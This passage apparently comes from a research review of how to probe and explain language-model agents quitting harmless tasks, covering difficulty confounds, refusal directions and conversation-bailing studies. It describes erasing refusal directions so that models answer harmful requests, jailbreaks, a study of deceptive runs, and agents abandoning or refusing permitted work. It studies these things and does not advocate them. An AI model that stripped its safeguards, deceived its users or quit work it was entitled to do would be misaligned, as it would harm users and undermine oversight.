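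Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, tried to predict whether a model would finish its reasoning within a token limit. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 problems from AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 62% of them. After 50 tokens, a probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a baseline that used repetition and the model's uncertainty about the next token. At token 150, the best of the 28 layers reached 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across five test groups.

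The probe beat the baseline by an average of 0.035 across nine positions in the text (p = 0.063). If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence for an advantage is weak. The scores may also be inflated, because the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with the value the same distance above it, so 0.4 became 0.6. If they did this separately for each test group of about 40 runs, random guessing would average about 0.58.

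Difficulty alone may predict the outcome better. In an earlier set of runs on the same problems, 41 of the 87 unfinished runs were on the last five problems of an exam, compared with 18 of the 113 finished runs. Predicting "unfinished" only for those problems gives an AUROC of about 0.66. The researchers had only one instrumented run per problem, so they could not compare finished and unfinished runs of the same problem.

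They also had the model always choose its most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition. The probe may therefore detect the start of an endless loop, which is almost the opposite of quitting, instead of an estimate of the remaining budget.

### Does worse output mean that a model is tired?

Models sometimes say that they are tired, and their output can get worse as they write. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combined three signs of deterioration into a Fatigue Index:

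FI = 0.40A + 0.35E + 0.25D

All three terms range from 0 to 1. A rises as the model attends less to the prompt. E rises when its next-token uncertainty is unusually low or high. D measures how far the activation has moved from its value at the end of the prompt.

The index mainly detects repetition. Most tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model, and no response was longer than 120 tokens. Across three datasets, the correlation between the index and repetition was 0.82 to 0.86, although the abstract gives 0.94. When the researchers used only the first 20 tokens, the correlation fell to 0.38 to 0.43. On one dataset, the index identified the most repetitive quarter of responses with an AUROC of 0.976, but uncertainty alone reached 0.954. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the index partly measures repetition twice.

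None of this shows that a model is reporting its internal state when it writes "I'm tired." The researchers did not compare the index with such statements, and they describe "fatigue" as an analogy, not a claim about experience. The index also rises sharply within the first five tokens, so if it measured tiredness, models would be tired almost as soon as they began to write. A model might write "I'm tired" after a long session because people often do. The statement would count as a report only if it became more common as the signals worsened in sessions of the same length, and changed when researchers altered those signals.

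### Testing for a drop before a quit

Comparing runs of the same task could show whether predicted remaining length is linked to quitting. If it is, the prediction should drop before any hint of stopping in runs that later quit, but not in matched runs that continue.

The probe from Merzouk and colleagues would need to predict the number of tokens left in the whole run, because an agent writes a separate response for each action. Choosing the training data is harder. In finished runs, the amount of text still to come matches the work left to do, so the probe could learn to estimate the work instead of where the agent will stop. Its prediction would then stay high until the agent quit. But training it on runs where the agent quit might turn it into an ordinary quitting probe.

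A partial solution is to give the agent the same folder of 200 files but ask it to convert 60, 100 or all 200. The researcher would train the probe on runs where the agent followed these instructions, then apply it to runs where the agent was asked to convert all 200 but quit. The probe could still learn to read the requested number from the prompt, so the agent might have decided early to quit even if the probe's estimate of the remaining work didn't drop.

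Suppose the probe gives these invented predictions:

| After file | Runs that finish | Runs that quit at file 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 125,000 tokens | 124,000 tokens |
| 50 | 118,000 tokens | 65,000 tokens |
| 55 | 115,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens |

The drop by file 50 would suggest that the activations reflect the stop ten files before it happens. It would not show that worry about length caused the stop, because quitting for any reason leaves less text to write. If the agent had an even chance of quitting at file 60 or finishing the task, the average remaining length after file 50 would be about 64,000 tokens, close to the probe's prediction.

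To test the cause, the researcher could give the agent an accurate count of the tokens left in its context in half of the runs. If the agent was quitting because it underestimated how much room it had left, both the drop and the quits should become less common with the count. If it was quitting because the files were difficult, the count should make little difference.

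## Does a probe detect the decision to quit or only a hard task?

Difficulty may cause models to quit, so a probe that detects only difficulty could appear to predict quitting. In the type-error experiment, the model was far more likely to stop without attempting a repair when the package had 258 errors than when it had 10. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of reasoning models on puzzles, found that the models mostly wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty they wrote less, even though they were well below their token limits.

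A probe meant to detect the decision to quit could easily detect difficulty instead, because activations contain information about difficulty before the model starts writing. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) used linear classifiers on activations at the last token of a question to separate questions the model could solve from ones it couldn't. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that probes could predict both how hard a question is for people and how likely the model is to solve it, and did so better than baselines that used the question's words or length.

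### Twenty runs of two tasks

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. It quits nine runs of task A and one run of task B. We score each run by its task's quit rate, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The score uses nothing from the run itself, so it can't distinguish the one run of A that continues from the nine that quit.

To compute the AUROC, we compare each of the ten quits with each of the ten runs that continued, which makes 100 pairs.

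| Task of the quit | Task of the continued run | Pairs | Which run scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | The quit |
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | The continued run |

The pooled AUROC uses all 100 pairs and counts each tie as half, so it is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs whose runs come from the same task. All 18 are ties, so it is 0.50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the same calculation for two real coding tasks, where an agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten.

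The two measures are related by

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × between

where "between" is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks and w is the share of pairs from the same task. Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the researcher adds tasks. With 50 tasks like A and 50 like B, there are 900 same-task pairs out of 250,000, so w is 0.36%. If a probe ranked every one of those 900 pairs correctly instead of guessing, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.002. With only one run per task, w is zero. A pooled AUROC then cannot by itself show that a probe detects anything about the individual run, as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out.

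### Predicting failure with the task held fixed

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this comparison for coding agents, but they predicted failure, not quitting. They replayed the runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. They cut each run after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, recorded the last token's activation at four layers, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would fail. No task appeared in both the training and test data. To compare runs of the same task, they used the tasks with at least one success and one failure, which left 142 for Laguna and 174 for Qwen.

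The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one configuration, for Qwen, was reliably above chance, at 0.551. On Laguna's runs, pooled AUROC was 0.107 higher than within-task AUROC. A baseline that used only the length of the text so far and the number of turns beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093, but the baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

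Pooled AUROC can get much higher without any information about the current run. In a set of 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, scoring each run by how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

The activations may still contain some early information about the run. The Laguna test had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of 0.554, so it could easily have missed one of 0.53. Information also seems to build up as some agents work. Among Llama 3 runs that lasted at least ten turns, a predictor based on visible behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed near 0.50 for 20 turns, while the pooled AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.67.

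Ruan and colleagues reported much higher numbers for their failure probes, including a pooled AUROC of 0.86 after the first round in one setting. Such early predictions may mostly reflect how hard the task is. In another setting, the AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. This rise could mean that the probe tracks how the run is going, but it could also occur because the agent learns how hard the task is by starting it.

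Within a task, quitting may be easier to predict than failure, because quitting is the agent's own action, while failure depends on tests the agent may never see. The near-chance results are therefore a reason to be cautious about pooled scores, but we can't use them to predict how well a quitting probe would do.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Difficulty also confounds probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The test mixed 750 easy maths problems, of which Qwen3-8B solved 85.1%, with 750 hard ones, of which it solved 32.1%. From these figures, the "easy" or "hard" label alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe still worked within each group, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones, but problems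 within a group also differ in difficulty. The study had only one run per problem, so it could not compare correct and incorrect runs of the same problem.

Bulut reconstructed this result with a different model and a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed close to chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Scoring each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

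In a follow-up analysis, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems and found exceptions in three, where the probe could distinguish failures from successes after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with little reasoning. With the problem held fixed, these two probes may have detected that the model was going to cut its work short. But the two problems had only 67 failures in total, and Bulut did not test a text baseline, so the first four tokens may have predicted failure as well as the activations did.

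*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested both explanations, visible text and difficulty. Its probe read a 2.6-billion-parameter model's activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, leaving out responses that had already stated an answer. The paper compared the probe with several predictors that had no access to the activations:

| Predictor | AUROC |
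|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| A classifier based on word frequencies | 0.641 |
| The probe | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

If token confidence were the only baseline, activations would seem to add 0.243, but DeBERTa ties with the probe. That tie depends on how responses are labelled. Some responses contained more than one final answer. Judging these by the first answer instead of the last lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. A study of quitting should therefore fix its labelling rule in advance.

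The study used a second set of puzzles to test whether the probe detects only difficulty. A baseline using token confidence and six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of proof steps, had an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe alone had 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement included zero. The probe did better when the study compared two answers to the same puzzle, ranking the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, but a word-frequency classifier did so in 75%.

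This signal depended on how soon the model would answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner and 52% of the time otherwise. Within a problem, the probe seems to have predicted an early finish, as with the short failures in Bulut's data. On school maths problems, it ranked only 53% of same-question pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

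Difficulty is also the main influence on a signal that requires no probe, the certainty with which a model chooses each token. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in all five models tested, average certainty over a response separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness came mostly near the end.

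A detector can keep most of its score when the question is held fixed. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared three detectors of made-up answers on two sets of questions. On one set, all three scored nearly as well when comparing answers to the same question as when answers to all the questions were pooled. On the other, one detector's score dropped noticeably and the other two lost less.

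### An error signal that does not stop the model

A model's activations can contain signs that its reasoning is going wrong even as the model continues. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B's answers to maths problems would be wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 when it read the end of the reasoning. In a separate test on the first step alone, the probe scored 0.787 and a word-frequency classifier scored 0.590. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave its wrong answers an average of 4.55 and its correct ones 4.87.

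To control for difficulty, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems. In four models, wrong solutions scored 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than correct ones to the same problem. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these differences would correspond to a within-problem AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.69, far below 0.95. In a fifth model, trained for reasoning, correct solutions scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bulut notes that this check used complete solutions, so the first-step result has no control for difficulty.

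Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because four attempts to use it did not meaningfully improve the answers.

| Attempt | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction during reasoning | Between 6 points lower and 4 points higher |
| Generate 12 solutions and pick the one with the lowest error score (3B model) | 62%, against 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote |
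| Ask the model to revise its answer | 3 points lower when it always revised; 1 point higher when it revised only wrong answers |
| Blend in activations from a correct solution in equal parts (3B model) | Fell from 65% to 0% |

These tests don't rule out a causal role. Picking among finished solutions doesn't intervene on the model. The poor result suggests that the probe could barely distinguish solutions to the same problem, as we would expect if it mostly tracked difficulty. The blended activations made the output incoherent, so we can't infer much from it about what the original activations do. In another test, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers, but the test didn't clearly fail.

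Despite the error signal, these models went on to write wrong answers and expressed confidence in them. A probe that detects a failing attempt could therefore give many false alarms if used to predict quitting.

Difficulty can even coincide with longer work. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes how strongly difficulty registers from how much more work follows. People who failed a visual puzzle had typically spent less time on it than people who solved it, whereas reasoning models' failed attempts were longer than successful ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, not between runs of one model. On a relational reasoning task, whether the models' failed attempts were longer or shorter depended on the analysis.

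### Isolating the decision to stop

A "difficulty" probe might therefore mix three signals: the task is hard, this attempt is going wrong, and the agent is going to stop. No published study of quitting appears to have separated them. A researcher could try to separate them by comparing runs of the 200-file job that have made similar progress. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study.

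To evaluate its failure monitor, *StopLoss* matches runs on progress by comparing them only at points where they have cost about the same. With this matching, a baseline that used only the number of steps had an AUROC of 0.471 to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the comparisons were between different tasks, so they did not control for difficulty.

To study quitting, the researcher could save one run after file 50 and continue it many times. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used a similar approach to study deception. They sampled several runs from one starting state and kept one honest and one deceptive run. They then generated 50 continuations from selected points in each run to estimate how likely deception had become.

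A probe applied at file 50 would give every continuation the same score, so the researcher should let each one convert three more files and apply the probe after file 53. Runs that have already stopped or hinted at stopping should be left out. Any difference in score must then come from what happened during those three conversions, so a text baseline would need that part of the transcript as input too.

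The next step is to match the runs on how well they are going. If the agent quits after botching file 52, the probe may be detecting the botched file. The researcher would check the converted files, put runs with the same number of errors into a group g, and compute

matched AUROC = Σ P_g N_g A_g / Σ P_g N_g

where P_g is the number of quits in the group, N_g is the number of runs that continued, and A_g is the AUROC within the group. Every group contains runs from only one task and one branching point.

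It would also help to compare these runs with ones in which the agent worked to the end but converted files incorrectly. Another comparison could change the incentive to stop without changing the files. A note added after file 50, similar to the grading notes in the type-error experiment, could offer credit either for each file or only for all 200.

| Comparison | Signal that the task is hard | Signal that the attempt is going wrong | Signal that the agent will stop |
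|---|---|---|---|
| Quits and continued runs from the same branching point | Same | Probably higher in quits | Higher in quits |
| The same runs, matched on errors | Same | About the same | Higher in quits |
| Failed and successful runs, all worked to the end | Same | Higher in failed runs | About the same |
| Credit per file and credit only for all 200 | Same | About the same | Lower where the agent quits less |

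If a probe's pooled AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.70 among runs from the same branching point, and to 0.52 after matching on errors, the probe was mostly detecting task difficulty and the state of the attempt. The evidence for a stopping signal would be much stronger if the AUROC stayed at 0.70 after matching and failed runs did not score higher than successful ones. The note about credit also changes the text and therefore the activations, so the probe should still separate quits from continued runs that received the same note.

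This takes many runs. With 100 branching points, each with three runs that quit and seven that continued, a probe performing at chance would average a within-task AUROC of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.56. Matching on errors leaves fewer pairs, so detecting the same effect would take more runs.

Matching can't fully control for how hard the model expects the task to be. The remaining files are equally hard in every continuation, but a messy file 52 might make the agent expect them to be harder. The probe could detect that expectation before the agent has decided to stop. Generating more continuations from file 53, as in the test for a commitment point, would show whether the agent had already decided to stop.

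## Is quitting the same as refusing inside the model?

An agent that quits a harmless job may write what sounds like a refusal, such as "I can't continue with this", so the internal signals that make models refuse harmful requests might also make them quit. No published study appears to have tested this on unprompted quitting. The closest experiment compared refusing with bailing in one model and reported a separate signal for each, but its design has serious gaps.

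### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction per model largely controlled whether it refused. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

r = mean(h on harmful instructions) − mean(h on harmless instructions)

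They computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each fixed template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that was best at both removing and causing refusals, with little other effect on the model.

To cause refusals, they added r at one layer. To remove them, they erased the direction at every layer and token:

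h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, so the formula subtracts the part of the activation that points along r. Erasing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga with the direction added, Gemma 7B said it could not provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

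The effect of erasing the direction varied. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of one set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but to only 22.6% when it had its default one.

A bigger problem for studying quitting is that the formula compares harmful with harmless instructions, so r can mix recognising harm with deciding to refuse. Converting 200 files involves no harm, so quitting that task could plausibly share only the decision to refuse.

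### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that three models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the accepted harmful requests had activations closer to those of other harmful requests, and the refused harmless requests had activations closer to those of other harmless requests. At the last template token before the reply, the activations were instead closer to those of other requests that received the same response, whether acceptance or refusal. The models therefore seemed to represent harm at the first position and refusal at the second.

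The researchers computed one direction at each of the two positions. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse, so they designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After the request, they asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

| Steering on a harmless request | Reply to the request alone | Reply to the question about harm |
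|---|---|---|
| None | Usually helps | "No" |
| Harm direction | Refuses more often | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses more often | Mostly stays "No" |

The harm direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction did not. But "No" is also a natural start to a refusal, so the refusal direction may just make such words more likely. Zhao and colleagues also think it mainly carries surface-level refusal signals.

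Reducing the amount of computation can also separate harm detection from refusal. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. After two passes, a probe on one model detected harm as well as it did at full depth, but the paper's measure of refusal had fallen to 78% of its full value. After one pass, harm detection was at 96% and refusal at 16%. The model also did worse on other tasks after one pass, so the two-pass result is clearer evidence.

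Researchers disagree about where in the network the harm and refusal signals separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and grew much larger in the late layers. In the two models studied in *HARC* (2026), the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and separated most in the late ones.

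Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and found that refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal. The model's judgements of right and wrong used a wider range of moral information. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on this wider information too. An ordinary coding job should contain little of either the harm signal or the wider moral information, so if quitting uses the same mechanism as refusal, something else, such as difficulty, would have to activate it.

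Comparing directions at the token just before the reply can also be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations there varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. The typical size of the cosine between two random directions is roughly

1/√d

where d is the number of dimensions and a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. This gives 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions but 0.26 for 15. In three of the models, Reblitz-Richardson's threshold for a cosine larger than chance was between 0.41 and 0.51. A cosine of 0.3 between a quitting direction and a refusal direction at this token would therefore be no evidence that they overlap.

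### Refusals that say "I can't"

A model often quits with a claim that it can't continue, which is different from a claim that the request is forbidden. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models refuse or decline to answer directly. Requests in one set needed abilities the model lacked, those in another treated it as human, and others were incomplete, ambiguous or harmful. For each set, the researchers computed a direction from 32 of its requests and 32 benign ones.

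In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The safety refusals formed one cluster, and the requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities formed another. The typical cosines may overstate how much the kinds of refusal share, because most of the directions used the same pool of benign requests. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the benign requests were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between their directions would be 0.5 even if the two kinds had nothing else in common.

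Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more often. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the benign ones whichever direction the researchers used. Differences in refusal rate between directions would be hard to see at that strength, but the directions did change the wording of the replies. The direction derived from requests beyond the model's abilities produced replies that stressed impossibility, even though the test included requests the model had answered without steering. If quitting works similarly, "I can't" could reflect the type of refusal signal and not the model's actual abilities.

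Erasing directions was more informative. With the main safety direction erased, models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous, humanising and unsupported requests. Erasing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models, while erasing the main safety direction alone reversed only 2% to 14% in the same test. That low figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that erasing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse. Either way, if a study erased only a safety direction and quitting didn't change, it could have missed a component that quitting and refusing share.

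Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal. They found several independent directions, as well as whole regions in which every direction worked. They also found that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Erasing one can change how strongly the other appears in later layers, because the layers mix them. Showing that two directions are independent therefore requires intervening on the model as well as finding a cosine of zero.

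### Refusing or making up an answer

In November 2026, Kazei studied refusals caused by missing knowledge rather than harm. In two of three small models, probes predicted better than the question's text whether the model would refuse or make up an answer. In steering tests, this signal controlled little of the response.

Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B once, at the last token before its reply. The table shows results for 30 questions of each type, with steering strength relative to the typical activation size.

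| Response without steering | Push towards refusal (0.9 times) | Push away from refusal (1.2 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% open like a refusal, but only 30% are refusals | None open like a refusal |
| Refusal | All remain refusals | 77% become wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 63% open like a refusal, and 57% are still correct | 93% are still correct |

The model's refusals nearly always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". When its activations were pushed towards refusal, it often wrote "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing it to begin with the opening words of a refusal, without changing any activations, also turned about a third of wrong answers into refusals. The direction used for the push therefore seems to control the opening words, and the rest of the response seems to follow from them.

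Kazei found the refusal direction with a probe, with a sparse autoencoder and by direct optimisation. The three directions were 50° to 81° apart, yet all produced the same refusal openings. Different directions can have the same effect, so a low cosine similarity between a quitting direction and a refusal direction would not prove that they work separately.

All 147 of this model's refusals were to questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. It never refused an obscure question about earlier events, even though it got about two-thirds of those wrong. The reason it gave for refusing matched what triggered the refusals, but lacking an answer was not enough to make it refuse. Kazei did not test whether this refusal direction overlaps with the one for harmful requests. Each question also needed only a short answer, so the experiment did not show what happens when the model abandons a longer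 task.

### Leaving a conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, measured bailing, which is closer to quitting because it ends an interaction. They gave models three ways to leave: a tool to call, a fixed phrase to write, and a well-being check after each reply that asked whether they wanted to continue. The instructions said the choice wouldn't end the conversation.

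On real conversations from two public collections, three open models bailed in 0.28% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the method. These figures are too high for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the earlier replies, and continuing another model's conversation could raise the rate up to fourfold. Second, some apparent exits were mistakes. In 1,852 of the 8,319 cases where Qwen2.5-7B chose to leave after the check, it had misread the check as more text to rewrite or translate, or as information it had asked for. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.06% to 7%.

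BailBench is a set of 1,630 prompts covering 163 situations in which some models leave. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI models, 2.2% for Anthropic models and 3.9% for open models. Of the prompts, 1,460 involve harmful requests, so BailBench provides little evidence about ordinary work.

Bailing and refusing did not always occur together. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model bailed without refusing. In another case, a model refused to help a user hide evidence of a bomb in a crowded building but stayed in the conversation, apparently because it could still talk the user out of it. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, made models refuse less but tended to make them bail more.

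Evidence from models with the refusal direction removed is less clear. In versions of Qwen3-8B modified in this way, the rate of bailing without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. But for the tool and the fixed phrase, the researchers estimated this rate for each prompt as

P(bail without refusing) ≈ P(bail) × P(no refusal)

Suppose a model's refusal rate falls from 90% to zero while its bail rate stays at 30%. The estimate would still rise from 3% to 30%. With the well-being check, bailing fell in two of the three modified versions.

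A few of the benign cases look more like quitting. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out an error, and wrote that it might otherwise give more incorrect information. In another conversation, it called the exit tool 13 times, then wrote that nothing had happened and that it would produce the requested story. Trying to leave clearly did not mean that it was unable to continue.

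### Separating bailing from refusing in Gemma-3-12B

Ensign and colleagues left open whether a single direction controls bailing and how bailing differs from refusing inside a model. An exploratory study posted on a forum examined both questions using Gemma-3-12B and the BailBench prompts. In each run, the model first replied to a harmful request, either complying or refusing, and then answered the well-being check by writing a tag that meant "continue" or "leave". The author generated 32,600 runs, presenting the two options in both orders, and kept the roughly 16,000 in which the order did not change the outcome for the main analysis.

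At layer 31, the author recorded the activation at the last token of the well-being check, before the model answered it, and computed two directions:

b = mean(h | complied, left) − mean(h | complied, continued)

r = mean(h | refused, continued) − mean(h | complied, continued)

The first formula holds compliance fixed and the second holds continuing fixed, which should help separate the behaviours, but each direction still affected both. One possible cause is that both formulas subtract the same group of runs. If those runs had milder requests, for example, both directions would include the difference in harm. The refusal direction also came from activations after the first reply, so it may partly represent that the model has already refused rather than its decision to refuse.

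To separate them, the author searched a sparse autoencoder for a feature that changed bailing strongly and refusing very little, and found one. The author then removed this feature's direction, f, from the refusal direction:

r' = r − (r·f̂)f̂

For instance, if r is (3, 4) and f̂ is (1, 0), then r' is (0, 4), which has no component along f. In the final test, the feature changed how often the model left but barely affected refusals, while r' changed how often the model refused but barely affected leaving.

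Half of this result may follow from the timing. According to the write-up, the author applied the bailing feature only during the well-being check, after the model had replied to the harmful request, so the feature could not have changed whether the model refused. The earlier finding that the original bailing direction affected refusals suggests that the author also tried it during the first reply, but the write-up does not describe such a test. The other half is more informative because r' acted on the first reply and could have affected the later choice to leave. Subtracting f made the two directions perpendicular, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent.

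### Explaining the choice changes it

The texts that most activated the bailing feature were definitions, policies and answers to common questions, not expressions of distress. The author therefore suspected that explaining a choice makes the model more likely to leave, and tested this by changing the well-being check without any steering. The original check made an explanation optional. Requiring one before the tag more than doubled the bail rate, and forbidding one roughly halved it.

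This is the study's most useful result for research on quitting, because it doesn't depend on the feature's label or on steering. The author suggests that explaining makes the model more reflective, which makes it harder to justify continuing a harmful conversation. A simpler possibility is that the text the model writes about the harmful request before choosing influences its choice. The author did not test whether removing the feature cancels the effect of requiring an explanation, so the feature and the prompt could work in different ways.

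The feature did not seem to work by redirecting the model's attention to the earlier harmful exchange. In 50 samples with strong steering in either direction or none, the share of attention on the first turn stayed at about 23% to 24% across six layers, even though bailing changed a lot. However, an average could hide changes in individual parts of the model.

In a separate experiment, the author read the chain of thought of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It usually justified leaving with safety rules. It rarely left after complying, and its few explanations for doing so looked like role-play. After producing a revolutionary manifesto, for example, it wrote that leaving would suit the theme.

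The internal evidence comes from one model, one of the three exit methods and mostly harmful prompts. Ensign and colleagues found that the exit method affected which prompts led a model to leave, so the feature may not work for the other two methods. The write-up also doesn't describe a random-direction control for the steering. More importantly, the model lost nothing by leaving, whereas an agent that quits a file conversion leaves work undone.

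The effect of asking for an explanation could still carry over to quitting. An agent told to justify each step might quit more or less often than one that isn't. A quitting study should therefore ask for reasons only after the agent has stopped, or compare runs with and without the request.

### What would show that a harmless quit uses refusal machinery?

A higher refusal score before a quit would be a useful first sign that quitting resembles refusing inside the model, but the score could also rise because the model is preparing an apologetic closing message. If adding a refusal direction made the agent stop, that would also prove little, since adding it makes models refuse almost anything. Erasing the direction is a better test, as in the steering design proposed earlier.

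With the 200-file job, the researcher would first build two refusal directions. One would compare harmless requests the model wrongly refuses with similar ones it accepts, so that harm doesn't explain the difference. The other would use requests beyond the model's abilities. The researcher would also build a mixed direction, as Joad and colleagues did, and a quitting direction from runs that share the same first 50 files. The researcher should take all four directions at the token just before the agent acts, before any hint of stopping.

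| Test | Expected if quitting shares machinery with refusal | Expected if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the mixed refusal direction during the file job | Fewer quits, and the extra files are correct | About as many quits |
| Erase only the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities | Fewer quits, if the shared part concerns claims of inability | About as many quits |
| Erase the quitting direction, then send requests the model normally refuses | Fewer refusals | About as many refusals |
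| Erase random directions that vary as much as the refusal direction | Little change in either behaviour | Little change in either behaviour |

The agent should end the job with a "submit" command whether it quits or finishes, so that the stop can be measured separately from the wording of a refusal. Suppose the agent is converting 200 files and quits after file 60, saying "I can't continue". If erasing the refusal direction changes the message to "Here are the first 60 files" but the agent still submits after file 60, the direction controls only the message. If the agent instead converts all 200 files, the direction affects the stop itself.

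The third test matters because erasing a refusal direction could reduce quitting just by making the model more compliant in general. If erasing the quitting direction also reduced refusals, the case for a shared mechanism would be stronger, especially if the model still classified harmful requests as harmful. If, in the same model, erasing the quitting direction reduced only quitting and erasing the refusal direction reduced only refusals, the two behaviours would probably have separate mechanisms, at least for that kind of task.

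## What can attribution show about the causes of a stop?

The tests so far begin with a suspected cause, such as length or refusal, and check whether it predicts or changes the stop. Attribution works backwards from the stop, so it can also find unsuspected causes. Nobody appears to have published an attribution analysis of an agent quitting a job it could finish. The closest is Anthropic's analysis of a behaviour that sometimes ends with the model giving up.

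### Choosing the quantity to explain

After file 60 of the 200-file job, the quantity to explain is

M = (score of the stopping token) − (score of the continuing token)

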